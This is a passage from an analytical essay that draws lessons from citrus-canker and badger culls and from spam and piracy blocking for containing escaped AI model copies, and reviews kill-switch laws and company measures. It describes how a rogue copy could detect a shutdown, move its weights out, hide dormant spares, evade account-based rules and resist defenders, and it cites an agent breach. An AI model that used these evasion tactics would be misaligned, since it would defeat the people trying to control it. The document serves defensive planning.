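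Three hurricanes and a tropical storm then crossed the peninsula in 2004. They left 80,000 acres of commercial groves for crews to clear, according to the National Research Council's *Strategic Planning for the Florida Citrus Industry* (2010). Crews were removing 120,000 trees a week, but 32,000 acres remained when Hurricane Wilma arrived in October 2005. Officials estimated that the 1,900-foot rule would now require destroying another 168,000 to 220,000 acres. At the same pace, and at the average density of the groves already destroyed (about 129 trees per acre), that would have taken roughly three and a half to four and a half years, with a new hurricane season every summer. The US Department of Agriculture ended the eradication programme in January 2006, after the federal government had spent more than $1 billion, and Florida repealed the rule soon afterwards.

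Compensation took much longer. The state had set it at $55 per backyard tree, but the Florida Supreme Court, in the 2004 ruling that upheld the cull, held that this was only a minimum and courts could award more. Juries in four counties later did so, as Florida's Third District Court of Appeal recounts in *Lopez-Brignoni vs. Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (2020). The first verdict, in Broward County, added only about $34 per tree to what homeowners had already received, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida to pay $11.5 million for cutting citrus trees*. In Orange County a court valued each tree at $344, and interest and fees roughly doubled that to $700, according to Schneider's *Owners to get $42 million for citrus trees Florida destroyed*. The 620,377 backyard trees with no known infection would have cost the state $34 million at $55 each, or $213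 million before interest at $344 each.

Homeowners who won in court were not guaranteed payment. Governor Rick Scott vetoed $37.4 million that lawmakers had approved for homeowners, and the state's Supreme Court let the veto stand, according to Health News Florida's *Justices Reject Challenge To Scott's Citrus Veto*. In 2019 an appeals court ruled that the state had to pay homeowners in Lee County more than $13.6 million even though the legislature had not approved the money (Cooper, 2019). A year later, the Third District Court of Appeal overturned a judgment against 97,302 homeowners in Miami-Dade and rejected the state's argument that their healthy trees had been a public nuisance.

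### What happened when England culled badgers

Badgers can infect cattle with bovine tuberculosis. British officials began culling badgers in 1973. In the 1980s they tried a "clean ring" strategy, testing badgers around affected farms and culling at setts (burrows) where they found infection. Reviewers in 1986 questioned whether the strategy worked and whether the government could afford it, according to *Wild Animal Tuberculosis*.

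The government then ran a randomised experiment, which nobody had done for foot-and-mouth or canker. The Randomised Badger Culling Trial lasted from 1998 to 2005 and covered 30 areas of about 100 square kilometres each, all with high rates of cattle tuberculosis. *Spatial Targeting for Bovine Tuberculosis Control* describes how the researchers grouped the areas into ten sets of three and randomly assigned a different policy to each area in a set. In "proactive" areas, teams culled badgers about once a year on all the land they could enter. In "reactive" areas, they culled only on or near farms with recent outbreaks in cattle, much as a ring strategy would. In the remaining areas, they surveyed badgers but killed none.

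Cattle tuberculosis rose in the reactive culling areas compared with the areas without culling, and the government ended reactive culling in 2003. Because it ended early, there is less evidence about reactive culling than about proactive culling, and the size of the increase is uncertain.

During proactive badger culling, cattle tuberculosis fell modestly inside the culled areas but rose on the land just outside them, as Jenkins, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2010) report in *The Duration of the Effects of Repeated Widespread Badger Culling*. After culling stopped, the benefit inside grew for a time and the harm outside disappeared, but three years later the benefit was no longer detectable.

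### How a partial cull can increase infection

The usual explanation is that culling disrupts the badgers' social groups. Each group mostly stays in its own territory, which limits how many other badgers and cattle each badger meets. When a cull removes some of a group, the survivors range further and badgers from elsewhere move in. Any that have tuberculosis can then infect more animals.

A simple calculation shows when this would cancel out the cull. Suppose that a cull removes a share s of the infected badgers and that each survivor then causes m times as many infections as before. Total new infections fall only if

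(1 − s) × m < 1.

A cull that removes 30% of the infected badgers backfires if the survivors each cause over 43% more infections than before. If it removes 80%, the survivors would each have to cause more than five times as many infections as before for it to backfire.

Small culls also have more edge relative to their area. If the disturbance reaches two kilometres beyond the culled land, a circular cull of 100 square kilometres disturbs another 83 square kilometres around it. A circular cull of five square kilometres disturbs another 28, almost six times the culled area. This could explain why the local, reactive culls did worse than the widespread ones.

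The trial's results fit this explanation. For example, the harm outside the culled areas disappeared once culling stopped and the badgers could settle down again. But comparing cattle herds cannot show directly that badger movements caused the changes.

Some statisticians and ecologists now doubt that proactive culling had any effect. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2024), in *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle*, reanalysed the trial and challenged the original conclusion that culling reduced the disease. Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024), two of whom had worked on earlier analyses, replied in *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling*. They estimated a 91.2% to 99.5% probability that culling had helped inside the culled areas. In a companion paper, Mills and colleagues also found consistently high probabilities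 that culling had done harm in neighbouring areas during the trial.

Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025), in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, replied that Mills's team had analysed numbers of outbreaks instead of rates, fitted models too complex for the data, left out outbreaks that laboratories had not confirmed, and made errors in their Bayesian analysis. The objection about rates is not decisive, since a model of counts can still allow for the number of herds in each area. Unconfirmed outbreaks include both real infections and false alarms, so there is a case for leaving them out as well as for including them. The objection about complexity is harder to dismiss, because the comparison between proactive culling and no culling rests on only 20 areas and a few modelling choices can change the answer. Neither side argues that the benefit was large.

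### Long jumps and displacement in software

A rogue copy can make a long jump without a storm, because a shared password or software flaw can link it to machines anywhere. In tests, copies have already moved across borders. The thick-tailed column of the table is therefore the better guide for software, but even that may be too optimistic, because risk in that column still falls somewhat with distance.

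Florida's inspectors partly addressed this problem after the hurricanes by using weather data to predict where the wind had carried the bacteria and searching those groves first. The equivalent for computers is to follow the links a copy could have used, such as logins, payments and large outgoing transfers, wherever they lead. This search can miss a jump if the copy has deleted the logs, but it avoids shutting down a thousand machines because one might be infected.

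Displacement would begin when a copy detected that defenders were closing in. It might notice that neighbouring machines had gone silent or a password had stopped working, then move to a host outside the ring. How much warning it needs depends on the size of its weights. The largest models would need hours to move, but at one byte per parameter, a model with 26 billion parameters could send its weights over a one-gigabit connection in about three and a half minutes. If defenders shut down 40 hosts at a rate of one a minute, a model of that size on the last host would have time to send its weights elsewhere about ten times. Disconnecting all 40 hosts from the network at once would leave it no time to do so. A copy whose weights are already public or stored elsewhere needs only enough time to send a short command.

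The formula for badgers applies here too. Suppose ten copies are running and defenders remove six. If the other four react by spreading three times as fast, they cause 20% more new infections than the original ten would have. Removing eight would cut new infections by 40%, even if the remaining two also tripled their rate. Defenders may therefore do better to watch quietly for a few hours and find more copies before shutting any down, unless the copies are spreading or doing damage too quickly to wait.

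Unlike a badger, which moves only after its group has been disturbed, a capable copy could prepare for a cull. Before anyone detected it, it could place spares outside any likely ring and leave them inactive so that they attract no attention. Cutting every connection at once would not reach those spares. A copy could also learn the defenders' rules. Canker bacteria could not aim for a tree 2,000 feet away, but if defenders always shut down every host under the same account, a copy could open its next account under another name.

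Displaced badgers also settle down after a cull, while a copy that has moved can keep spreading from its new host. But to move, a copy has to log in, transfer data or pay for a machine, and each of these steps can leave a record with someone other than the owner of the infected host. Defenders who arrange to monitor those records before starting a shutdown may see where the surviving copies go, a chance the badger culling teams did not have. A simpler copy that cannot detect a shutdown would not flee, and defenders would then have only the long jumps to deal with.

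## Blocking or disconnecting internet providers with innocent customers

A copy that escapes a ring needs somewhere else to run, so defenders might act against hosting companies as well as individual machines. Network operators, companies and courts have tried this against spam, malware and pirated football broadcasts. They blocked ranges of addresses, seized a company's domain names or cut a provider off from the internet because some customers were abusing its service. The results range from a large but temporary success achieved with few resources to outages for millions of innocent people.

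### Blocklists that grew on purpose

Many mail servers check the numerical internet address each message comes from against a blocklist and refuse mail from listed addresses. In the early 2000s one such list, SPEWS (the Spam Prevention Early Warning System), deliberately included the addresses of innocent customers. According to a December 2002 message on the mailing list of NANOG, the North American Network Operators Group, SPEWS first listed a spammer's own addresses. If the spammer's internet provider did nothing, SPEWS added neighbouring addresses, then more of them, and finally the provider's whole network.

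Supporters hoped that the neighbours would complain or leave until keeping the spammer cost the provider more than the spammer paid. Suppose a spammer pays $5,000 a month and 400 neighbours pay $50 each, or $20,000 together. The provider loses money by keeping the spammer if more than a quarter of the neighbours would leave as a result. But if spammers pay $20,000 and only 40 neighbours pay $2,000 together, the provider would earn more by keeping the spammers, even if every neighbour left. Pressure through neighbours therefore works best on providers that earn most of their revenue from innocent customers.

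SPEWS had two levels, one for direct sources of spam and one that added their neighbours, but Titley (2002) complained on the same mailing list that the first level included a company's servers and a home network that had never sent spam. In another NANOG message, a member objected that a provider had removed an abusive customer, but its entire network had been listed in the meantime. This is a serious flaw, because a provider has little reason to remove abusive customers if doing so doesn't get it off the list quickly.

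Nobody seems to have measured how many spammers lost their hosting because of SPEWS, or how many innocent customers lost mail. Other lists were more restrained. One NANOG contributor said the list run by Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, rarely escalated. In January 2007 a group that thought SPEWS might be dead started a successor in the same style, APEWS (2007). The group wrote in its launch notice that this would be its only public message, so innocent customers had nobody to appeal to.

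Another reason to block neighbouring addresses, besides pressure, is that spammers change addresses, so a list of single addresses soon goes out of date. Mao, Xie and Yu examined the accuracy of blocking whole clusters of addresses, then proposed defining the clusters by domain name records as well as by network. The problem of adjacency arises here too, because two neighbouring addresses may have unrelated operators.

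### McColo and four months of less spam

McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, was a much better target than most. It housed the control servers of several botnets, networks of infected computers controlled remotely. These botnets sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008). The two main companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off on 11 November 2008, after the journalist Brian Krebs brought them evidence he had spent months collecting.

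Estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus saw a fall of about 60% and thinks the lowest figures came from organisations that counted only the mail its blocklists had let through. Clayton, in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, confirmed the drop at a medium-sized British internet provider. A filter there had discarded up to 900,000 messages a day to nonexistent addresses. After the shutdown it discarded about 50,000 a day, according to a summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Blocklists also became less useful for a while, because the spam that disappeared was mostly the kind they had been catching.

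Martin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) reported that spam began to rise again within two weeks of the shutdown. Internet News' *Spammers Working to Regain Lost Ground* reported that by mid-January Google was seeing 156% of the volume on the day after the shutdown. Google put the initial fall at 70%, so this was still a little under half the old level. Spam returned to its old level in the second half of March (Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) gives the recovery time as four months). If spam stayed 60% down for two weeks and then recovered steadily, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam.

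Spam could recover because the computers were still infected and had only lost contact with their controllers. McColo briefly came back online through another network operator, Telia, and its bots were sending spam again before Telia cut it off a few hours later. Cleaning the computers would have meant reaching a great many owners or getting legal authority to act without them.

It is unclear how many legitimate customers McColo had, but disconnecting it was probably worthwhile because it hosted such a large share of the problem and cutting it off required little cooperation from other firms. Disconnecting most other providers would achieve less.

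### No-IP and the cost of not asking

No-IP, a service run by the company Vitalwerks, gives a fixed name to devices whose addresses keep changing, such as a camera on a home connection. This is also useful to malware operators, because infected machines can use the name to find a control server that has moved. In June 2014 Microsoft sued Vitalwerks and two individuals. Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, wrote that criminals frequently exploited No-IP's infrastructure to infect people's computers. On 26 June a court in Nevada allowed Microsoft to take control of 23 of No-IP's domains. *Microsoft Seized No-IP Domains, Millions dynamic DNS users affected* (Paganini, 2014) reports that the malware network had infected an estimated 7.4 million machines.

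Microsoft took over the domains on 30 June without warning No-IP. It was supposed to block the malicious names and keep the others working, but its systems could not properly filter and answer all the requests, as Ullrich (2014) noted the next day in *Microsoft No-IP Takedown*. In *Details on Microsoft Takeover*, No-IP reports that nearly 5 million names stopped working and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. No-IP says that only a small number of names were the target.

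Microsoft began returning the domains after two days. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that the last users were back online after nearly a week. In the settlement, Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not been knowingly involved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, strongly criticised the seizure but agrees that it took down the two botnets. It is unclear how long they stayed down.

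No-IP says it would have removed the abusers if Microsoft had asked. It has an interest in saying so, and warning a provider can alert the criminals. But a private request would have delayed Microsoft by a few days at most, and No-IP's main response to the seizure does not suggest that the seizure worked better than a request would have. Techdirt's *After Microsoft Returns All Of No-IP's Seized Domains And Settles Lawsuit* quotes No-IP as saying that it had set up a way to reduce the risk of future seizures.

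### How one address comes to serve thousands of sites

No-IP's innocent customers suffered because they shared domains with the abusers. Sharing an internet address exposes customers to the same harm and is even more common. IPv4, the older but still widely used address system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. They are scarce and expensive, so hosting companies put many websites behind one address. A browser looks up a site's address, connects to it, and only then sends the site's name. An internet provider that blocks the address drops the connection before the name is sent, so every site behind that address becomes unreachable.

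*On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, found that fewer than 0.2% of .com, .net and .org domains have an address to themselves. Even among the million most popular domains, only 9% do. Van der Sar's *Growing IP Address Sharing Raises Collateral Damage Risks for Pirate Site Blocking* reports that the ten busiest addresses serve more than 80 million domains. Sharing has also increased. In 2015, 0.9% of the addresses in the data carried 80% of the domains, and by 2024 only 0.2% did.

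Internet providers can instead block a site by name, but newer encryption can hide the name from them. LaLiga, Spain's top football league, cited this obstacle in court.

People who browse the web share addresses too. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) looked for addresses whose traffic rises and falls smoothly over the day, which happens when many people's habits average out. Less than 2% of active addresses fit this pattern, but they produced over 40% of traffic. A website that blocks one of them to stop one attacker may turn away hundreds or thousands of other visitors.

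### Football blocks in Spain

Since February 2025, Spanish internet providers have followed a December 2024 court order to block, during matches, addresses that LaLiga links to pirate streams. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), whose volunteers run tests from their own connections, measured the effect between January and June 2026 in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. It found 7,441 blocked addresses, which were used by 554,507 of the 9.2 million domains it checked (about 6%). Only a few of those domains belonged to pirates. Others belonged to Amnesty International chapters, the Australian Senate and Australia's gambling self-exclusion register.

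The damage depended mainly on how each company assigned its addresses.

| Company | Blocked addresses | Domains affected | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 | 226 |
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 | 2.7 |

Cloudflare and Squarespace handle traffic between visitors and customers' sites, so a few addresses can serve many customers. Amazon mostly rents out separate machines and services, each with its own address. The Cloudflare figures also vary widely around their average. In most match hours, blocking 4 to 20 addresses cut off more than 400,000 domains.

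These figures probably leave out many blocks. OONI found 7,334 of the addresses on the network of a single provider, Digi, which intercepts connections in a way that one test can detect. Other providers' blocks take several tests to confirm. Cloudflare partly sponsored the research, which is a reason for caution, and LaLiga disputes the method and has called its own blocking "focused, precise, and without collateral impact on legitimate services". However, OONI publishes its measurements and its lists of affected domains and addresses, so LaLiga could identify any entries that are wrong.

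LaLiga has claimed that blocking cut piracy by 40–60%. TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard* says that even a 40% reduction would be unprecedented, though not impossible in short bursts. Most providers lift the blocks soon after the match, so any effect on the addresses themselves ends then. *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (Camiña, 2026) reported in September that the blocks had resumed with the new season. On 27 November 2026, Spain's Constitutional Court declined to hear a challenge from RootedCON, a cybersecurity association, without ruling on whether the blocks are lawful (Van der Sar, *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*).

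### Football blocks in Italy

Italy's system, Piracy Shield, blocks for much longer. Since February 2024, copyright holders have entered IP addresses and domain names into a platform, and Italian internet providers have had to block them within 30 minutes. No official checks the entries first. In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues checked a leaked copy of the secret list against websites that show whether an address is on it. By June 2025, copyright holders had listed 10,918 IP addresses, and 98.6% were still blocked.

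Blocking those addresses, and a few of the listed names, also affected 7,114 domain names that were not on the list, of which 1,931 still answered requests. The researchers looked at the pages and found that 617 had to do with streaming and 510 were unrelated to it, including the sites of a car mechanic, a nunnery and several shops. They could not classify the other 804. More than half of the sites they could classify were therefore plausible targets themselves, which gives some support to the idea that abusers cluster.

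The count of innocent sites is a minimum, and some incidents affected far more. In the system's first month, blocking one Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable. Domains hit by accident stayed affected for about 320 days on average.

Because the blocks last so long, they also affect customers who use the same address one after another. Hosting companies reassign an address when a customer leaves, but the block remains. Sommese's team examined 1,012 blocked addresses on one leasing marketplace and found that 250 had already gone to different companies. A Portuguese hosting firm rented a blocked address, lost email contact with its Italian customers and asked for a replacement, but never learned why the emails had failed.

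The Italian data also show what would happen if the authorities widened blocks as SPEWS did. Addresses come in ranges of 256, and the table shows the share of the affected ranges that the pirates' known addresses filled.

| Hosting company | Blocked addresses | Ranges of 256 containing them | Share of those ranges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GZ Remittance | 1,035 | 15 | 27% |
| NexonHost | 834 | 31 | 11% |
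| OVH | 719 | 494 | 0.6% |
| Hetzner | 191 | 162 | 0.5% |

Blocking entire ranges at GZ Remittance would add fewer than three addresses for each one already listed. At OVH, a large European host, it would add about 175. Widening every block by the same amount would therefore be tolerable at GZ Remittance but far too broad at OVH.

### Whether pressure makes providers police their customers

A NANOG message from June 2002 defends escalation as a last resort when a provider has ignored every other request. Later cases give this argument limited support. The companies that carried McColo's traffic acted within days of seeing the evidence, although they faced embarrassment rather than a blocklist. LaLiga says in *the committee on economic affairs trade and digital transformation* (2025) that it has built a group of cooperating companies so that blocks do not affect third parties. The league reports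 addresses to one of these companies, CDN77, instead of blocking them, and CDN77 cuts off the streams. It is hard to know whether these companies cooperate because they fear being blocked or would do so anyway.

Some innocent customers leave a blocked provider. In November 2026, the blocks made the support forum of Movistar, a Spanish internet provider, unreachable, even though Movistar belongs to the group that had obtained the court order with LaLiga. Van der Sar reports in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order* that the forum had moved from Cloudflare to Amazon by the next day, though nobody has confirmed why.

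Cloudflare has not given in after nearly two years of blocks. It has challenged them in court, and in May 2025 LaLiga said that 38% of the piracy of its matches passed through Cloudflare. Sites that depend on Cloudflare for protection against attacks may find it hard to leave, and most of the sites blocked in Spain have few Spanish visitors. The blocks then put pressure on customers but very little on Cloudflare.

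A fine puts the cost directly on the provider. Italy's communications regulator fined Cloudflare €14 million, and a court in Rome upheld the fine in July 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*. Cloudflare said it would appeal. Fines are slow, but they don't take innocent customers' websites offline, as blocking an address can.

In Italy, providers often cannot respond to pressure because nobody tells them about it. Sommese and colleagues recommend notifying the owners of blocked addresses immediately and publishing the list of those addresses, so that hosting companies can look for the abuser and ask for the block to end. SPEWS at least made its demand clear, since providers could see their own addresses on its list.

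The biggest problem is that abusers move. Of the 6,630 blocked domain names for which Sommese's team had address histories, 61% began pointing to at least one new address that was not on the list after the block. Nearly a tenth of all the blocked addresses were at GZ Remittance, which may mean that pirates gather at hosts that tolerate them. Pressure on honest providers could speed this up, and it may have little lasting effect on services that are easy to misuse. Eleven years after Microsoft's seizure, one No-IP domain, ddns.net, accounted for 4% of the names on the Italian list, or about 1,700. By October 2026 Italy had blocked more than 121,000 domains and 20,000 addresses, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). The number of addresses had nearly doubled in 16 months, which suggests that blocking had not discouraged the pirates.

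### Providers that rent accelerators

Blocking a rogue copy's address would cut it off only from networks that apply the block. The copy would keep running and could connect through another machine. The provider that owns the hardware can stop the copy and usually knows which customer is paying for which machine, so a request to that provider should come first. If copies need days to spread, as Zhou and Freeman expect of small models, waiting a few hours for an answer would do little harm.

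The shared-address problem is also milder for rented machines. The Amazon figures suggest that one rented address typically serves few sites, so disconnecting it harms few other people. The risk to innocent users is greater when defenders know only the address an attack comes from. Hsu and colleagues found that 14% of the traffic from massively shared addresses came from cloud providers, mainly through proxies that pass on other people's connections. A copy that hides behind such a proxy shares its visible address with many innocent users.

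A large copy would have more trouble moving to a new provider than a spammer does, because it needs scarce hardware. A botnet's controllers need only a few ordinary servers, so they can recover even if 95% of hosting companies refuse them. A copy of a model with 5 trillion parameters would need more than sixty accelerators. Suppose that 200,000 suitable accelerators are free to rent worldwide and that providers with 95% of them screen their customers well. The lax providers could still host an outbreak, but their 10,000 accelerators would limit it to about 160 such copies at most.

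Owners of accelerators also have more to lose. A company with 1,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each has $30 million of equipment in a building that is easy to find, so it can't easily reopen under a new name after a disconnection. But pressure from innocent customers is weaker when accelerators are scarce, because those customers can't credibly threaten to leave. They also suffer more if someone disconnects their provider. Even short outages at large clouds are expensive.

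Disconnecting a provider would probably achieve less against independent copies than it did against McColo's botnets. Those bots stopped because they depended on central servers for instructions. A copy makes its own decisions, so cutting off one provider leaves copies elsewhere running. Disconnection would work as it did with McColo only if many small programs relied on a few large copies for instructions. Even then, defenders would need to wipe the machines before the provider reconnected, since a few hours online were enough for McColo's bots to resume.

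These advantages mostly disappear for small models. A model that runs on a handful of cheap TV boxes does not need an accelerator provider, and its copies could spread across home connections much as spam bots did. Many of those homes share an IP address with hundreds of others, so blocking the address would cut off the other homes and leave the copy in place.

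## Legal powers to clean or shut down other people's machines

Blocking a network address doesn't stop the copy running behind it, so eventually someone has to act on the machine itself, which usually belongs to someone else. Since 2021, US courts have several times let the FBI delete malware from private computers without the owners' consent, but all of those computers were already infected. Acting on uninfected computers near them would require a different legal power, and under the closest existing powers, the owners and their customers mostly bear the losses.

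### Cleaning infected computers under warrant

In early 2021, hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, email software many organisations use, and installed web shells, small scripts for getting back in later. Microsoft disclosed the attacks on 2 March. Owners cleaned thousands of servers, but hundreds in the US still had web shells at the end of the month. In April the FBI used those web shells to make the servers delete the scripts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*.

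The legal basis was Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Since a 2016 amendment, it has let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers across the country. NetSec.news' *FBI Removes Malicious Web Shells from Hundreds of Corporate Exchange Servers* reports that this was thought to be the first court-approved clean-up since the amendment, and that the FBI did not get the companies' permission. The FBI removed only one hacking group's web shells, and did not patch the flaws or look for other malware. It planned to email owners whose contact details were public and to ask internet providers to tell the others.

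In December 2023 the FBI went a little further against the KV botnet, which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to hide where their attacks came from. The botnet was made up of hundreds of home and small-office routers, mostly Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates. With a court's approval, the FBI deleted the malware and blocked communication between the routers and the devices that controlled the botnet. The block was a weak form of hardening because it lasted only until the owner restarted the router. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice warned in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* that the routers were still vulnerable, and it urged owners to replace them. The FBI again notified owners directly or through their providers.

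The third operation removed PlugX, malware that another Chinese state-sponsored group had used to steal information. French police and the security company Sekoia.io led the effort, using a command that made infected machines delete the malware. Between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, the FBI used the command on about 4,258 computers and networks in the US under nine warrants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The FBI notified owners through their internet providers, and owners had to install any security updates themselves. The public learned of the operation only in January, The Record reported.

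None of this is a precedent for acting on healthy neighbouring computers. The part of Rule 41 that allows these nationwide clean-ups applies to computers that somebody has damaged without authorisation, so it does not cover healthy ones. The method would not work either, because the FBI reached the Exchange servers and the PlugX machines through the intruders' own tools, and a healthy machine has none. Officials would have to break in, perhaps through the flaw they wanted to close. Even an infected host may be hard to get into, because a rogue copy need not accept commands from anyone.

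The FBI also tested its commands on the KV and PlugX malware beforehand to make sure they would not disturb the machines' normal work. Shutting down a computer near a rogue AI copy would deliberately interrupt that work. Intruders may also resist. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*, hackers tried and failed to stop an FBI operation against their botnet of more than 200,000 devices. A capable AI copy might resist harder.

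### Hosting providers' terms of service

A cloud provider can act faster than a court because its customers have usually agreed to terms that let it suspend an account at once if the account endangers its systems or other people. A healthy host that shares an account or a credential with an infected one could fall under such a clause, since the rogue copy may be about to use that host. The argument is harder to make for a customer whose only link to the copy is running the same software as an infected host.

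When a provider shuts down a customer's machines, the customer bears most of the loss. Providers typically limit their liability to something like a credit on the next bill, which is worth little to a shop that could not take orders for a day. Fear of losing customers is the main restraint on providers. It probably prevents many careless shutdowns, but it also makes providers reluctant to cut off paying customers.

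This reluctance could protect a rogue copy. A provider may do nothing about a registered company that pays on time and breaks no rules, even if an outsider insists that the company is a front for an escaped model. Running a model is not in itself illegal, and the provider would have to take the outsider's word against its customer's. Proof that the weights were stolen would make the decision much easier. If the weights are public, the provider may have no clear grounds to act until the copy does harm.

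### Emergency powers over networks and equipment

Governments have broader powers for emergencies, though legislators wrote most of them for other dangers. Section 706 of the US Communications Act lets the president close or take over facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Congress added this power in 1942 for telephones and telegraphs, and it is unclear whether it covers a data centre. The government must compensate owners if it uses or controls their facilities, but it does not have to compensate customers who lose their service.

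In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. This is the closest existing counterpart to a livestock cull, and it could cover machines that hold no rogue copy. But the emergency must threaten serious damage, for example to human welfare or national security, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. A single copy on a rented server would probably not qualify, and by the time an outbreak was clearly serious enough, it might be too late for a ring strategy to contain it.

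New British proposals would set a lower bar. In August 2026 the government tabled amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centres and other critical firms to disable or remove a particular supplier's equipment. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that the minister would not have to tell the supplier, and could forbid the firm to discuss the order. The cybersecurity minister, Liz Lloyd, said the powers "mean we can act before a threat materialises". The equipment would not have to be infected, so the power would be preemptive. But it would target equipment by supplier, and the machines near a rogue copy often come from many suppliers. The firm replacing the equipment would presumably bear most of the cost, as British telecoms companies did when they had to remove Huawei's.

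In September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers such as a "kill switch" for dangerous AI systems, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The authorities could switch off a whole data centre as a last resort, according to Antipov (2026) in *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр*. One data centre can hold the machines of thousands of unrelated customers, so switching it off would be much like a contiguous cull. It would select machines by location, which is a poor guide to how a copy spreads.

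The government's next amendment, of 19 October, was milder. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with the details left to later legislation and consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that a clause tabled that month would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But inspection doesn't destroy anything, and it could make some shutdowns unnecessary.

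### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to stop their systems, cut off users and suspend risky accounts. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

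The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, or something less drastic, if it determined that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include a system resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying could cost $20 million a day, more than 14 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, so few companies would risk it even if they thought an order was wrong.

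The bill would do little about a copy that had left its developer's control. The department could give orders only to the company responsible for the system, which can't switch off a stolen copy on somebody else's server. A hosting company would be covered only if it also sold access to such a system and earned enough from it. If the weights are public, there may be no company to give the order to.

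The bill might not even have covered the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that incidents during structured testing don't count, and the breach began in a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. A government lawyer could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they broke into another company's systems, but the bill's wording does not settle this.

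The closest thing to a ring in the bill is the power to have a company suspend accounts or patterns of use that the department considers risky, even if the account owners have done nothing wrong. The bill provides no compensation for the owners or the company. It requires the department to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the system. Moving those services could spare many innocent users, if the earlier version does not have the same problem.

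### What companies can shut down themselves

Companies do not need new laws to stop their own agents, and several announced ways of doing so in 2026. After the July breach, OpenAI introduced a rule that staff must pause any agent activity an AI monitor flags as dangerous, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitor works by reading the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and it wants shutdowns to become fully automatic in severe cases, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

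The table compares this rule with three other measures that Axios describes.

| Measure | What it can stop | Whose machines it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Agents that OpenAI is running | OpenAI's own |
| Anthropic's automated monitoring | Risky actions by models it monitors | Systems under Anthropic's control |
| MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | A request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account | Customers' systems that rely on credentials it can block |
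| Licensed chips, proposed in 2024 | Any work on a chip without a valid licence | Those of everyone who owns such a chip |

The first two measures would help against an AI copy inside the developer's data centre but not against one outside. They also depend on detection. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time, so an attack of this kind could easily go unnoticed until after the copy had left.

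MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product closer to a ring strategy, which lets an operator halt every agent in a company's account because one of them is misbehaving. The company chooses this itself and bears the loss, so nobody has to settle a legal question. But blocking credentials stops only an agent that needs them. A copy that already has its weights and a rented machine elsewhere could keep running without them.

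Only chip licensing could stop a copy on a stranger's hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, proposed that advanced AI chips should need a valid licence to run. The issuer could then stop the chips near a rogue copy by refusing to renew their licences. With week-long licences, chips would stop an average of three and a half days after the refusal, which is too slow for most rings. Daily licences would cut the average to 12 hours, but a fault at the issuer could then stop every licensed chip in the world within a day. The proposal also needs international agreement, and it would do nothing about small models on ordinary household devices.

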